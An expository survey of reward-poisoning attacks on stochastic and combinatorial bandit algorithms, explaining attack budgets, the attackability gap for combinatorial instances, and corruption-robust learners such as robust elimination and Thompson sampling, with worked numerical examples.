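# Corruption-robust combinatorial bandits: attack budgets and when a learner can be forced off the optimum

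## What is a combinatorial bandit, and what can a reward-tampering attacker do?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one option, or arm, from a fixed list and receives a random reward with an unknown average. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The learner must therefore divide its rounds between trying arms it knows little about (exploration) and picking the arm that has given the best rewards so far (exploitation). News sites and advertising platforms run bandit algorithms, and the model also describes how patients are assigned to treatments in a trial.

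In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a set of items at once. For example, a navigation service picks road segments to form a route, a shop picks products for a ranked list, and a marketer picks people to receive a free sample, hoping they will persuade their friends. The learner uses feedback on individual items to work out which set is best, so an attacker who can falsify some of that feedback can mislead the learner. The amount of falsification needed depends on the problem. In some instances a small amount is enough, while others resist attack even when the learner takes no precautions. Learners designed to handle tampering can limit the damage.

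### Base arms, super arms and feedback

The general model comes from *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit and Its Extension to Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2014). It has m base arms. In each round, base arm i has a random outcome X_i between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean μ_i, and μ is the list of all the means. A super arm S is a permitted set or list of base arms that the learner plays as one action. In routing, a base arm is a road segment and a super arm is a path. In ranking, a base arm is a product, with outcome 1 if the user finds it attractive, and a super arm is an ordered list of products. In an influence campaign, a base arm is a link between two people, with outcome 1 if the first person would persuade the second. The learner chooses the people to start with (the seeds), and this choice determines which links can affect the spread.

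Chen and colleagues give two reasons not to treat every super arm as an arm of an ordinary bandit. First, there may be too many super arms to try each one even once. For example, there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten products out of a hundred. Second, the learner would throw away information, since observing the delay on one road segment helps the learner estimate the delay on every route that uses it.

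The learner sees more or less of this information depending on the type of feedback. Under semi-bandit feedback, it sees the outcome of each base arm that its super arm triggers, as when a navigation service logs the delay on every segment driven. Under total-reward feedback, it sees one number for the whole action, such as the total travel time.

Playing a super arm does not always trigger, or reveal, every base arm in it. If a user reads a ranked list from the top and stops at the first attractive product, the learner doesn't observe the products below. It observes the third product only if the first two fail to attract the user, which happens with probability (1 − μ_1)(1 − μ_2). When a network sends a packet along a path until it meets a broken link, the learner doesn't observe the links beyond the break. In an influence campaign, a link reveals its outcome only if the campaign reaches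 the person at the start of that link. The trigger probability p_i^S is the chance that playing S reveals base arm i, and p* is the smallest positive trigger probability in the instance. p* can be tiny. For example, if every product in a list of ten attracts the user half the time, the learner observes the tenth about once in 500 rounds.

Write r_S(μ) for the expected reward of super arm S. The regret over T rounds is the reward the learner loses by not always playing the best super arm:

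Reg(T) = T · max_S r_S(μ) − E[ r_{S_1}(μ) + … + r_{S_T}(μ) ],

where S_t is the super arm it plays in round t. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, and the literature speaks of a no-regret learner.

### The two-route example

Most of the arguments below use a small example with two routes from s to t. Route A is a single edge with mean cost 0.5. Route Q is two edges in a row, each with mean cost 0.4 in version 1 and 0.6 in version 2, so Q's mean total cost is 0.8 in version 1 and 1.2 in version 2. Every realised edge cost lies between 0 and 1. Route A is better in both versions, by 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. These differences are the suboptimality gaps of Q.

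The instance has three base arms (the edges) and two super arms (the routes), the larger of which contains two edges. To convert costs to rewards, we define the outcome of an edge as 1 minus its cost and the reward of a route as 2 minus its total cost. An edge's worst outcome therefore corresponds to a cost of 1.

### One round of CUCB

The standard learner for these problems is CUCB (combinatorial upper confidence bound), which Chen and colleagues derived from a classical algorithm for ordinary bandits. For each base arm i, it stores the number of observations so far, N_i, and their average. Before the first observation, N_i is 0 and the average is set to 1, the best possible value. Round t then runs as follows.

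1. *Estimate.* CUCB takes the stored average for each base arm.
2. *Add a confidence bonus.* It adds √(3 ln t / (2N_i)) and cuts the sum off at 1. The bonus is large for base arms with few observations and shrinks as they accumulate.
3. *Call the oracle.* It hands the m optimistic values to an optimisation routine, the oracle, which returns the super arm that would be best if those values were true. For routes this is a shortest-path algorithm.
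4. *Play.* It plays that super arm and sees the outcomes of the triggered base arms.
5. *Update.* For these base arms only, it raises N_i by one and recomputes the average.

Suppose that in version 1 the learner has played A 150 times and Q 50 times, and that its averages happen to be exact. In round 201 the bonus is about 0.23 for A's edge and 0.40 for each of Q's edges. Because the learner is minimising cost, it subtracts the bonus from each average. The resulting optimistic estimate is 0.27 for A and almost zero for each edge of Q, so the oracle returns Q, although the averages alone favour A. This extra play of Q lowers the bonus on its edges, and over time such plays become rare.

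Some problems have no known efficient exact oracle. For example, choosing the best seeds for an influence campaign is NP-hard, and a greedy algorithm guarantees only close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. An (α, β)-oracle returns, with probability at least β, a super arm worth at least α times the best one. Papers that allow such oracles compare the learner with αβ times the optimal reward, which is a more lenient benchmark than the full optimal reward used in the regret above.

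### Two assumptions about rewards

Guarantees for CUCB rest on two properties of the reward function. The first is monotonicity, which means that improving base arms never makes a super arm worse. Formally, if μ_i ≤ μ′_i for all i, then r_S(μ) ≤ r_S(μ′) for every S. Optimism depends on monotonicity because it ensures that overestimating the base arms also overestimates the best super arm, so the learner does not overlook that super arm by underestimating it.

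The second is bounded smoothness, which limits how far an error about the base arms can distort the value of a super arm. The version now in common use is due to Wang and Chen (2017), in *Improving Regret Bounds for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms*:

|r_S(μ) − r_S(μ′)| ≤ L · Σ_i p_i^S |μ_i − μ′_i|, for every S and all μ, μ′,

with the trigger probabilities taken under μ. The constant L is 1 when rewards simply add up, as in the two-route example. Wang and Chen prove that it is also 1 for the ranked lists described above, and that for influence campaigns it is at most the largest number of people whom any one person can reach through the network.

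The earlier condition of Chen and colleagues lacked the factor p_i^S, and their regret bound included a factor of 1/p*, which can be exponentially large. Weighting by p_i^S removes the 1/p* because a base arm that S rarely triggers also contributes little to the reward of S, so the learner can tolerate a larger error in estimating that arm. Suppose an error of δ would be harmless if S always triggered i. If S triggers i with probability p, an error of δ/p is also harmless, and about p · ln T/δ² plays of S are enough to reach it, compared with ln T/(pδ²) in the older argument.

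Some problems require a large L. Wang and Chen construct one in which each action reveals its base arm with probability p and, when it does, gives a reward of X_i/p, so the expected reward equals the arm's mean however small p is. The inequality then holds only with L = 1/p. For any learner, there is an instance of this problem on which the learner's regret is at least √(mT/p)/170 when T is at least 6/p.

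Under both assumptions and with an exact oracle, the regret of CUCB is at most 12L√(m d T ln T) plus terms logarithmic in T, where d is the largest number of base arms that one action can trigger. In the two-route example, the leading term is 0.11 per round after a million rounds and 0.013 after a hundred million. The constants are loose, but the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

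### What the attacker wants

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the feedback. In reward poisoning, an attacker sits between the environment and the learner and replaces some outcomes X_i with false ones. The environment doesn't change, so the roads are no slower than before, but the log is wrong. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, point to places in a large system where this could happen, such as the step that joins a reward signal to the action that produced it. An outsider can also poison rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that repeatedly runs searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

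Regret here is measured on the true outcomes. Lykouris and colleagues measure it on the tampered ones, but under their budget C the two differ by at most 2C, because tampering changes the learner's total reward and the best arm's total reward by at most C each.

An attacker may want to steer the learner to a target set M of super arms. Jun and colleagues count such an attack as successful if the learner plays the target in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) requires only that the learner play the target in a constant share of the rounds. Another attacker may only want to keep the learner off the best super arm, so that regret grows in proportion to T.

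Steering the learner to an inferior target also achieves the second aim. The reverse does not hold, because a learner can steadily lose reward by playing several bad super arms outside M. If every super arm in M is worse than the best one by at least Δ, a learner with regret R plays super arms in M at most R/Δ times in expectation, so a bound on true regret also limits steering. In the two-route example the aims coincide, because a learner kept off A can only play Q. For bandits without fixed reward distributions, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) treats promoting a target and increasing regret as separate aims, and names defence against target promotion as an open problem.

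### Who moves first

An action-aware attacker moves after the learner. The learner plays a super arm, the environment draws the outcomes, the attacker sees both and can change any of the outcomes, and the learner receives the result. Jun et al. and Liu and Shroff use this order for ordinary bandits, and *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) extends it to super arms.

An action-blind attacker has to commit earlier, before it knows which arm the learner will draw. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first sets a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The attacker then fixes the tampered values, knowing these rewards, the probabilities and everything from earlier rounds. Finally, the learner draws its arm at random using those probabilities.

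The order of moves matters only if the learner randomises. CUCB with a deterministic oracle does not randomise, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and its past data can compute the next super arm in advance. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that randomisation, which many robust algorithms rely on, does not help against an attacker who has already seen the draw.

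Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "attack" for the action-aware case and "corruption" for the action-blind one. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* calls the attacker of Lykouris and colleagues oblivious, although that attacker may react to all earlier rounds. Attackers also differ in what they know about the problem, which is separate from the order of moves. The attacker in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) knows every parameter of the problem and sees the noise in each reward, while the one Jun and colleagues study does not know the mean rewards.

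### Measuring the budget

The budget C is the total tampering allowed over T rounds, and papers add it up differently. Suppose that, in a round with three base arms and super arms of at most two, the attacker lowers the three outcomes by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the learner plays the second and third arms. Among definitions that measure tampering by its size, the one in *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (Xu and Li, 2021) would give the largest total for this round. In that paper, the attacker alters the outcomes of all base arms before the learner sees any.

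| Charge for one round | Used by | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed outcomes among those observed | *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* | 2 |
| Sum of the sizes of the observed changes | Jun and colleagues; Wang and colleagues (one observed outcome per round) | 0.4 |
| Largest change on any arm, observed or not | Lykouris and colleagues | 0.6 |
| Sum of the d largest changes, observed or not | Xu and Li | 0.9 |

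The first two rows are for action-aware attackers, who would not have tampered with the first base arm. The last two are for action-blind attackers, whose tampering counts against their budget even if the learner never sees it.

For clicks and other outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the first two measures agree if the false values are also 0 or 1. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, shifting a thousand outcomes by 0.01 each counts as 1,000 by number but 10 by size. No single change can exceed 1, so a guarantee against a total size of C also covers an attacker who changes at most C outcomes, but the reverse does not hold. The last two measures differ by a factor of at most d.

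### Notation

The same letters mean different things in different papers. The symbols below stay fixed from here on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Conflicting usage |
|---|---|---|
| m | number of base arms | K in Xu and Li |
| d | most base arms in one super arm; with random triggering, most that one action can trigger | K in Wang and Chen |
| T | number of rounds | n in Chen and colleagues |
| C | attack budget | C(T) in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* |
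| L | smoothness constant | B in Wang and Chen |
| M | target set of the attacker | all permitted super arms in Xu and Li |

An ordinary bandit is the special case where every super arm is a single base arm, so d = 1 and m is the number of arms, which most papers call K.

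## How can every ordinary bandit be steered cheaply when robust learners exist?

In an ordinary bandit, the learner plays one of m arms per round. An attacker can steer any no-regret learner to an arm of its choice with a budget that is a vanishing share of T. Yet some learners have regret of at most about mC plus a term that grows like a power of log T, so a small budget should do them little harm. These results are compatible once we account for which changes count toward the budget and what the learner knows about it.

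### Lowering every arm except the target

Jun and colleagues begin with an attacker who knows the mean of every arm. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged but, when the learner pulls any other arm, lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's mean a margin γ below the target's.

Suppose two arms succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to play the second. Each time the first arm succeeds, the attacker reports a failure with probability 5/9, so the arm's mean appears to be 0.4. The learner sees what looks like an ordinary bandit with means 0.4 and 0.5, and its regret guarantee applies to that bandit. Suppose it guarantees regret of at most 3,000 over a million rounds. Each pull of the first arm adds 0.1 to regret in the tampered bandit, so the learner can pull that arm at most 30,000 times in expectation. The attacker alters the reward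 on half of these pulls on average, or at most 15,000 rewards in expectation. Measured by the true means, the learner loses 0.4 in each of the remaining 970,000 rounds, or 388,000 in total.

In general, let R(T) be the learner's regret bound and D the largest amount by which a rival's true mean exceeds the target's. The learner pulls rivals at most R(T)/γ times, so

attack cost ≤ (D + γ) · R(T)/γ.

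For a learner with logarithmic regret, the attack requires total corruption on the order of log T. The attacker needs less corruption when the learner is better at avoiding inferior arms. Raising the target's rewards would take far more, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round and the attacker would have to corrupt the reward each time.

Real attackers rarely know the arms' mean rewards, but they see the true rewards before changing them and can estimate the means as they go. Jun and colleagues designed attacks that do this against UCB (the single-arm version of CUCB) and ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far but occasionally picks one at random. In one simulation with two arms whose mean rewards differed by 0.1, ε-greedy played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the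 attack.

Liu and Shroff designed an attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm. Their attacker subtracts from the reward its current estimate of the gap between the pulled arm and the target, plus a confidence margin for each arm's average. They prove that this works against any learner with logarithmic regret, with total corruption that is again logarithmic in T. In their simulations, this more general attack needed much more corruption against UCB than the attack Jun and colleagues had designed specifically for UCB.

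When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can skip the estimates and simply report 0 for every pull of a rival. The target then beats every rival by its mean reward μ_a, so by the derivation above the attacker needs a budget of at most R(T)/μ_a. This works because an ordinary bandit's arms are separate. In a combinatorial bandit, a rival can share base arms with the target, so that case needs a test.

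*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* extends the result to learners built for rewards without fixed distributions. An attacker can make any such learner with vanishing average regret play the target in all but o(T) rounds, using o(T) total corruption. The paper also proves a matching lower bound on the corruption needed by attackers who do not know the learner's algorithm.

### How low can the cost go?

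An attacker who knows the algorithm can sometimes succeed with total corruption that grows more slowly than log T. Jun and colleagues set UCB's confidence bonus for an arm with N pulls to 3σ√(log t/N), where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If the attacker makes a rival's average very low at the start, UCB takes a long time to return to it. If the attacker knows T in advance, a margin of about σ√(log T) limits each rival to a constant number of pulls, and the total corruption is on the order of mσ√(log T).

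A short calculation shows why the attacker cannot save much more. Late in the run UCB plays the target, so a rival with N pulls must have an average that lies below the target's by roughly its own bonus. If its true mean is Δ above the target's, the attacker must have lowered its rewards by a total of about

N · (Δ + 3σ√(log T/N)) = NΔ + 3σ√(N log T).

This is smallest at N = 1, where it equals Δ + 3σ√(log T). Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, proved the first lower bound on attack cost, for UCB, and gave an attack that matches it up to log log T factors. Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the common learners to exploit. ε-greedy keeps trying every arm at random, about log T times each under the usual schedule, and each of those tries adds to the attack cost.

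The √(log T) attack relies on lowering individual rewards by amounts that grow with T. That is impossible for clicks or star ratings, which have a minimum value. If the minimum is 0, a rival's average cannot fall below 0, and UCB keeps pulling the rival until its bonus alone is smaller than the target's mean. This takes about 9σ² log T/μ_a² pulls, so the total corruption is again of order log T, and it increases as the target's mean decreases.

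Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, worked out what happens when the target's mean is close to the worst value. In their model, the attacker adds false records to the learner's historical data before deployment and then has no further access. Each record must be a legal one, such as a rating between one and five stars, and the budget counts records. To leave the target's average ρ above the floor after about T genuine observations, the attacker needs about ρT false top ratings. To keep UCB away from the m − 1 rivals, it needs about 9σ² log T/ρ² false worst ratings on each. The total,

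ρT + 9σ²(m − 1) log T/ρ²,

is smallest when two-thirds of the records praise the target, and it is then of order T^(2/3)(m log T)^(1/3). For two arms with σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, this is about 59,000 records, compared with roughly 120 when the target's mean is 0.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that any attack of near-optimal cost on a target near the floor must spend a substantial share on promotion, which fits the way sellers on real platforms buy five-star reviews.

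An attacker who stays online can also promote a target whose true reward is always 0. It reports 0 for every rival and, with probability γ, reports 1 for the target. If the regret bound R(T) holds for every instance, the total corruption is at most γT + R(T)/γ, or 2√(T·R(T)) at the best choice of γ. This is still a vanishing share of T, so an attacker can steer the learner to any arm in an ordinary bandit, although some arms require much more corruption than others.

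Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the learner a test for detecting attacks. After every round, the learner puts a confidence interval around each arm's average, and it raises an alarm if an arm's intervals over time have no point in common. The test can detect the attack by Jun and colleagues on UCB, because that attack leaves the first pull of each arm untouched and then lowers the averages. Wang, Wang and Wang also prove that an undetected attack on UCB with a sublinear budget fails, with probability at least 1 − 1/T³, if the reward recorded for the arm pulled in the first round exceeds the target's mean by more than a threshold.

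With two arms, a false-alarm rate of 5% and σ = 1/2 (the usual value for rewards between 0 and 1), that threshold is about 1.56, which no such reward can exceed. With σ = 0.1 it falls to 0.31 and the test becomes useful. Even then, the test cannot detect an attacker who lowers rewards in the same way from the first pull, because the data look like uncorrupted draws from a worse arm.

### Learners that withstand an action-blind attacker

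The robust learners come from work on action-blind attackers. When the budget C is known, Lykouris and colleagues obtain regret of order (log T + C)/Δ_i for each inferior arm i, where Δ_i is its suboptimality gap. When C is unknown, their bound is larger, with C multiplied by m and logarithmic factors. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improves the bound for unknown C to roughly mC plus a term of log² T/Δ_i for each inferior arm. If C is of order log T, which is enough for the attacks above to ruin a learner with logarithmic regret, the 2019 learner has regret of only order m log T + log² T when the gaps are fixed.

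An action-aware attacker needs far less total corruption than an action-blind one to achieve the same effect. In the example with means 0.9 and 0.5, an action-aware attacker changes rewards only when the learner pulls the better arm, which becomes rare once the attack works. An action-blind attacker does not know when the learner will pull that arm, so it has to make the arm look worse in every round. It can lower the better arm's reward by more than 0.4 per round, or lower that reward and raise the other arm's by just over 0.2 each. Lykouris and colleagues count only the largest change in each round, so the second method counts as just over 0.2 per round. With either method, total corruption grows in proportion to T.

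An attacker who could predict the next arm would avoid most of this corruption, so the learners of Lykouris et al. and Gupta et al. both draw arms at random.

### The 2C argument

The protection can be derived in three lines for a learner designed for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3. Learners of this type randomise, and their regret bound R_adv(T), of order √(mT log m) for Exp3, holds for any reward sequence as long as nobody adjusts a round's rewards after seeing the draw. Let x_t(i) be the true reward of arm i in round t, y_t(i) the tampered one, I_t the arm the learner draws and i* the truly best arm. Let C be the sum over rounds of the largest change on any arm. In expectation,

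Σ x_t(i*) ≤ Σ y_t(i*) + C,

Σ y_t(i*) ≤ Σ y_t(I_t) + R_adv(T),

Σ y_t(I_t) ≤ Σ x_t(I_t) + C.

The first and third lines hold because tampering changes each total by at most C. The middle line is the learner's own guarantee, applied to the tampered rewards. Adding the three gives a true regret of at most R_adv(T) + 2C. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) also observe, in general terms, in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* that adversarial bandits already cover an attacker who moves before the draw.

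The bound is close to tight in the example. An action-blind attacker needs a budget of at least 192,500 to cause a regret of 388,000 in a million rounds against a learner with R_adv(T) = 3,000. Spending just over 0.2 per round achieves this with a total budget of just over 200,000.

An action-aware attacker did the same damage earlier with a total corruption of 15,000, although the formula would have given a regret bound of 33,000. The first line of the argument fails for this attacker. Let y_t(i) be the reward the learner would have seen if it had drawn arm i in round t. The attacker's rule determines these values before the draw, so the middle line holds. The last line also holds, because it concerns only arms the learner plays. But the rule lowers the best arm's reward by 0.5 on average in all million rounds, a total of 500,000, while the attacker uses up budget only in the 30,000 or fewer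 rounds in which the learner pulls that arm. If we instead count the arms the learner did not draw as untouched, the first line holds but the middle one fails, because the tampered rewards then depend on the draw.

Exp3 has regret of order √T even when nobody attacks. Gupta and colleagues reduce this to log² T with a learner that works in epochs of increasing length. It estimates each arm's gap from the previous epoch alone. In the next epoch, it pulls an arm with estimated gap Δ about 1/Δ² times, up to a logarithmic factor, at random moments. It never discards an arm for good, so an arm that looked bad because of tampering can recover.

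The random timing dilutes the attack if the attacker is action-blind. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds, the learner will pull a certain arm in about 100 of them, and the attacker uses a total corruption of 50 to lower that arm's rewards. Only about 1% of an action-blind attacker's changes affect rounds in which the learner pulls the arm, so the arm's observed average drops by about 0.005. An action-aware attacker can apply all 50 to the 100 pulls and lower the average by 0.5. Lykouris and colleagues also use dilution, but they run several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel and consult some so rarely that those copies receive almost none of the corruption.

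### Which comes first, the learner or the budget?

Learners can also withstand action-aware attackers if they are given the budget in advance, and such a learner exists for every sublinear budget. This is compatible with the result that every no-regret learner can be defeated with some sublinear budget, because there the attacker chooses the budget after seeing the learner. However, no single learner can withstand every sublinear budget.

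Yang and colleagues prove an attack result for two-armed bandits and a robustness result for general adversarial bandits. If a learner is unaware of the attack and has regret of order √T on every two-armed instance, a budget of order T^0.7 can force its regret up to order T^0.9, and other exponents trade off similarly. But a learner that knows the budget C can achieve regret of order √T + C log T. Exp3 divides each observed reward by the probability of having drawn the arm, so a small change to the reward of a rarely drawn arm has a large effect. Yang and colleagues' robust learner adds a compensating bonus whenever it draws an arm with a lower probability than before.

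For rewards with fixed distributions, Wang and colleagues use successive elimination. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm when its average trails the leader's by more than twice the confidence radius. After N pulls per arm, the radius is

√(log(2mT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where δ is the allowed probability of error. The first term covers ordinary noise. The second covers tampering, since an attacker with total budget C cannot move the average of N observations by more than C/N. With high probability the best arm therefore survives, whatever the attacker does. An arm with suboptimality gap Δ_i leaves after about log T/Δ_i² + C/Δ_i pulls, up to constants, and each pull costs Δ_i. Summing over arms gives regret of order

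Σ_i log T/Δ_i + mC.

Lykouris and colleagues had used the same widened intervals against action-blind attackers, but their analysis gave a bound of C/Δ_i per arm. The tighter bound matters when gaps are small.

The factor m is unavoidable here. Wang and colleagues consider m noiseless instances, in each of which a different arm has reward ε and the others have reward 0. The attacker reports 0 whenever the learner tries the rewarding arm, which its budget allows C/ε times. To find this arm, the learner must try about half of the arms C/ε times each, losing ε per try, so it loses on the order of mC. The factor m arises because the learner has to guard against tampering on every arm, even though the attacker uses its whole budget on one. For action-blind corruption with a known budget, Wang and colleagues give an extra regret of order C, without the factor m.

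### Paying for protection when nobody attacks

The widened intervals delay elimination whether or not an attacker exists. In an example with a million rounds and δ set to m/T, the arms have means 0.9 and 0.5, and the observed averages equal those means. With C set to 0, the learner drops the worse arm after about 710 pulls and loses about 280 in reward. With C set to 1,000, it drops the arm after about 7,270 pulls and loses about 2,900, even if every reward is genuine.

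Any robust learner must accept some extra regret of this kind. An attacker facing these two arms can report 0 for every pull of the better one, which uses an average of 0.9 of its budget per pull. If the learner gives up on that arm after fewer than about 1,100 pulls, a budget of 1,000 is enough to hide the arm's value for the whole run. To withstand this budget, a learner must therefore keep trying an arm that has only ever returned 0. If there is no attack and the arm's true reward is 0 while the other's is 0.5, those pulls add about 550 to the learner's regret. More generally, Wang and colleagues state that if a learner has regret R(T) without attack, some attack with a budget of order R(T) can make its regret linear.

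This determines what regret is achievable when C is unknown. Against an action-aware attacker, no learner can guarantee regret of order log T + C, because a budget of order log T would already cause such a learner linear regret. A learner with a guarantee of order T^a + C^b needs b ≥ 1/a, since its bound must be at least of order T when C is of order T^a. For example, if its regret without attack is of order √T, the second term must be at least C².

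Wang and colleagues reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that runs the elimination in phases, each twice as long as the one before and using only fresh data. The assumed budget starts at a cap of √T/m and halves each phase. Early phases eliminate arms slowly, which keeps the best arm safe. Once the assumed budget drops below the true C, the attacker may get the best arm eliminated in a phase of length ℓ, but the best remaining arm is then worse by at most about mC/ℓ. Only about log₂ C phases remain, with a combined length of order Cℓ, so the additional loss is of order mC². The total regret is of order √(mT) + mC², up to logarithmic factors.

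Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) use a simpler method in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Thompson sampling draws a plausible mean for each arm from that arm's probability distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. Their version shifts each distribution upwards by about C̄/N, where C̄ is the attack budget it is built to tolerate. This adds mC̄ to a regret bound of order √(mT log m). When the attack budget is unknown, they set C̄ to √(T log m/m), which keeps the added term no larger than the regret already in the bound. With two arms and a million rounds, this tolerates a budget of about 590, with no guarantee for larger budgets.

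Another option is to run about log₂ T copies of an elimination learner, each built for a different budget, and let a selection algorithm learn which copy to follow. Depending on the selection algorithm, Wang and colleagues obtain regret of order mC√T or √(mC)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The second bound is worse when C is small, but it stays below order T for budgets up to nearly T^(2/3), whereas the phased algorithm's bound reaches order T at a budget of about √T.

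The table compares these choices when the attacker is action-aware and the number of arms and the gaps are fixed. It leaves out constants and, in the last two rows, logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Regret without attack | The same for a million rounds | Budgets with guaranteed sublinear regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | log T | 14 | none that grow as fast as log T |
| Elimination built for a known C | log T + C | 14 + C | up to C, if C is sublinear |
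| Phased elimination, C unknown | √T | 1,000 | below √T |
| Selection among copies, T^(2/3) version | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | below T^(2/3) |

Without prior knowledge of C, Wang and colleagues conclude, there is no definitive rule for choosing among their algorithms for an unknown budget.

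## Which combinatorial instances can be steered with a small budget?

In an ordinary bandit, an attacker can steer any no-regret learner to a target arm by making every other arm look worthless. In a combinatorial bandit, this can fail for two reasons. An alternative may share base arms with the target, so the attacker cannot make it look worse without also making the target look worse. An alternative may also remain attractive even when it looks as bad as possible, as when a one-edge route competes with a two-edge target.

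*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues) turns these limits into a test that compares the target's true reward with the reward the best rival would have if every base arm outside the target had its worst value. If the target's reward is higher, an attacker with a small budget can steer any no-regret learner to it. If it is lower, no attacker with a sublinear budget can steer plain CUCB to it. The theorem assumes an action-aware attacker who knows all the means, and the budget C counts only the changed outcomes that the learner observes.

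Earlier work found the same kind of resistance in linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its known features. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), a study of reward poisoning in reinforcement learning, cites the linear and combinatorial results together as characterisations of intrinsic robustness, meaning robustness that comes from the instance rather than from an added defence.

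### Counting super arms

For ordinary bandits, an attack budget counts as small if it is a vanishing share of T as T grows. This criterion is too weak for combinatorial bandits. Suppose the attacker treats each super arm as a separate arm and uses an attack designed for ordinary bandits. The learner has to try every super arm other than the attacker's target, and the attacker has to change the outcome each time. If a super arm is a choice of ten products out of a hundred, even one change per super arm comes to about 17 trillion changes.

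That budget is still sublinear in T, because the number of super arms stays fixed while T grows. But the bound is vacuous until T exceeds 17 trillion. The number of super arms can be exponential in m, and so can the budget this attack needs. The criterion is just as weak for robustness, since an instance would count as robust even if the learner needed 17 trillion rounds to recover from a small attack.

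Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require the results to hold whenever the number of rounds T is at least a threshold T*, which in both of their definitions is at most a polynomial in m, d and 1/p*. Both definitions also refer to low-regret learners, whose regret is, with high probability, at most a polynomial in the same quantities times T^(1−γ), for some constant γ > 0.

An instance is *attackable* with respect to a target set M if, for every low-regret learner, there are an attack and a constant γ′ > 0 such that, for all T ≥ T*, the attack changes at most T^(1−γ′) outcomes and the learner plays super arms in M in at least T − T^(1−γ′) rounds, with high probability.

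An instance is *unattackable* with respect to M if some low-regret learner plays super arms in M in at most T/2 rounds even when an attack changes up to T^(1−γ′) outcomes, for some constant γ′ > 0. This must hold with high probability for every such attack and all T ≥ T*.

"Unattackable" is a stronger condition than "not attackable". An instance is not attackable if some learner with low regret escapes full control. An attacker might still bring that learner to the target in 90% of the rounds, or fail at only a few horizons. An unattackable instance has a learner that spends at least half of its rounds outside M at every horizon beyond T*. The definitions therefore allow instances that are neither attackable nor unattackable.

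### The attackability gap

Let O_S be the set of base arms that super arm S can trigger, and let μ[S] be the list of means after we replace every entry outside O_S with the worst value, 0. The attackability gap of S is

gap(S) = r_S(μ) − max over S′ ≠ S of r_{S′}(μ[S]),

and the gap of a target set is that of its most promising member:

gap(M) = max over S in M of gap(S).

The theorem states that an instance is attackable with respect to M if gap(M) > 0 and unattackable if gap(M) < 0.

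In the two-route example, the target is Q and the only rival is A. The reward is 2 minus the total cost, so A is worth 1 at its worst, while Q is worth 1.2 in version 1 and 0.8 in version 2. The gap is therefore +0.2 in version 1 and −0.2 in version 2, so the attacker can hide A's advantage only in version 1.

### The attack, and why it works

Suppose gap(M) > 0, and let S be a member of M with a positive gap. Whenever the learner observes a base arm outside O_S, the attacker reports the worst value for that arm. The attacker leaves all other outcomes unchanged, so it uses none of its budget in rounds when the learner plays S.

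The learner now receives feedback that matches an instance with means μ[S]. In that instance, S is the best super arm and every other one is worse by at least gap(S). As in the single-arm attack, the learner's regret bound R(T) then limits it to R(T)/gap(S) plays of other super arms. Each such play reveals at most d base arms, and therefore

C ≤ d · R(T)/gap(S).

Balasubramanian and colleagues use m in place of d, which gives a slightly looser bound. If R(T) is a polynomial P times T^(1−γ), the attack cost stays below T^(1−γ/2) once T^(γ/2) exceeds Pm/gap(S). This gives the exponent γ′ = γ/2 and the threshold T* that the definition requires.

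This bound depends on the number of super arms only through the learner's regret. A learner such as CUCB stores its estimates by base arm, which lets it handle trillions of super arms but also helps the attacker, because one false report about a product counts against every list that contains it. CUCB's regret is logarithmic in T, and the attacker needs a budget of at most log T times a polynomial in m, d, 1/p* and 1/gap(S).

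One step of the argument needs care when outcomes determine what the learner sees. For example, if the attacker erases a click on the third product in a ranked list, the learner's log shows a user who clicked on nothing but never looked at the fourth product. No genuine instance with means μ[S] would produce this log, so the learner's regret guarantee does not strictly apply.

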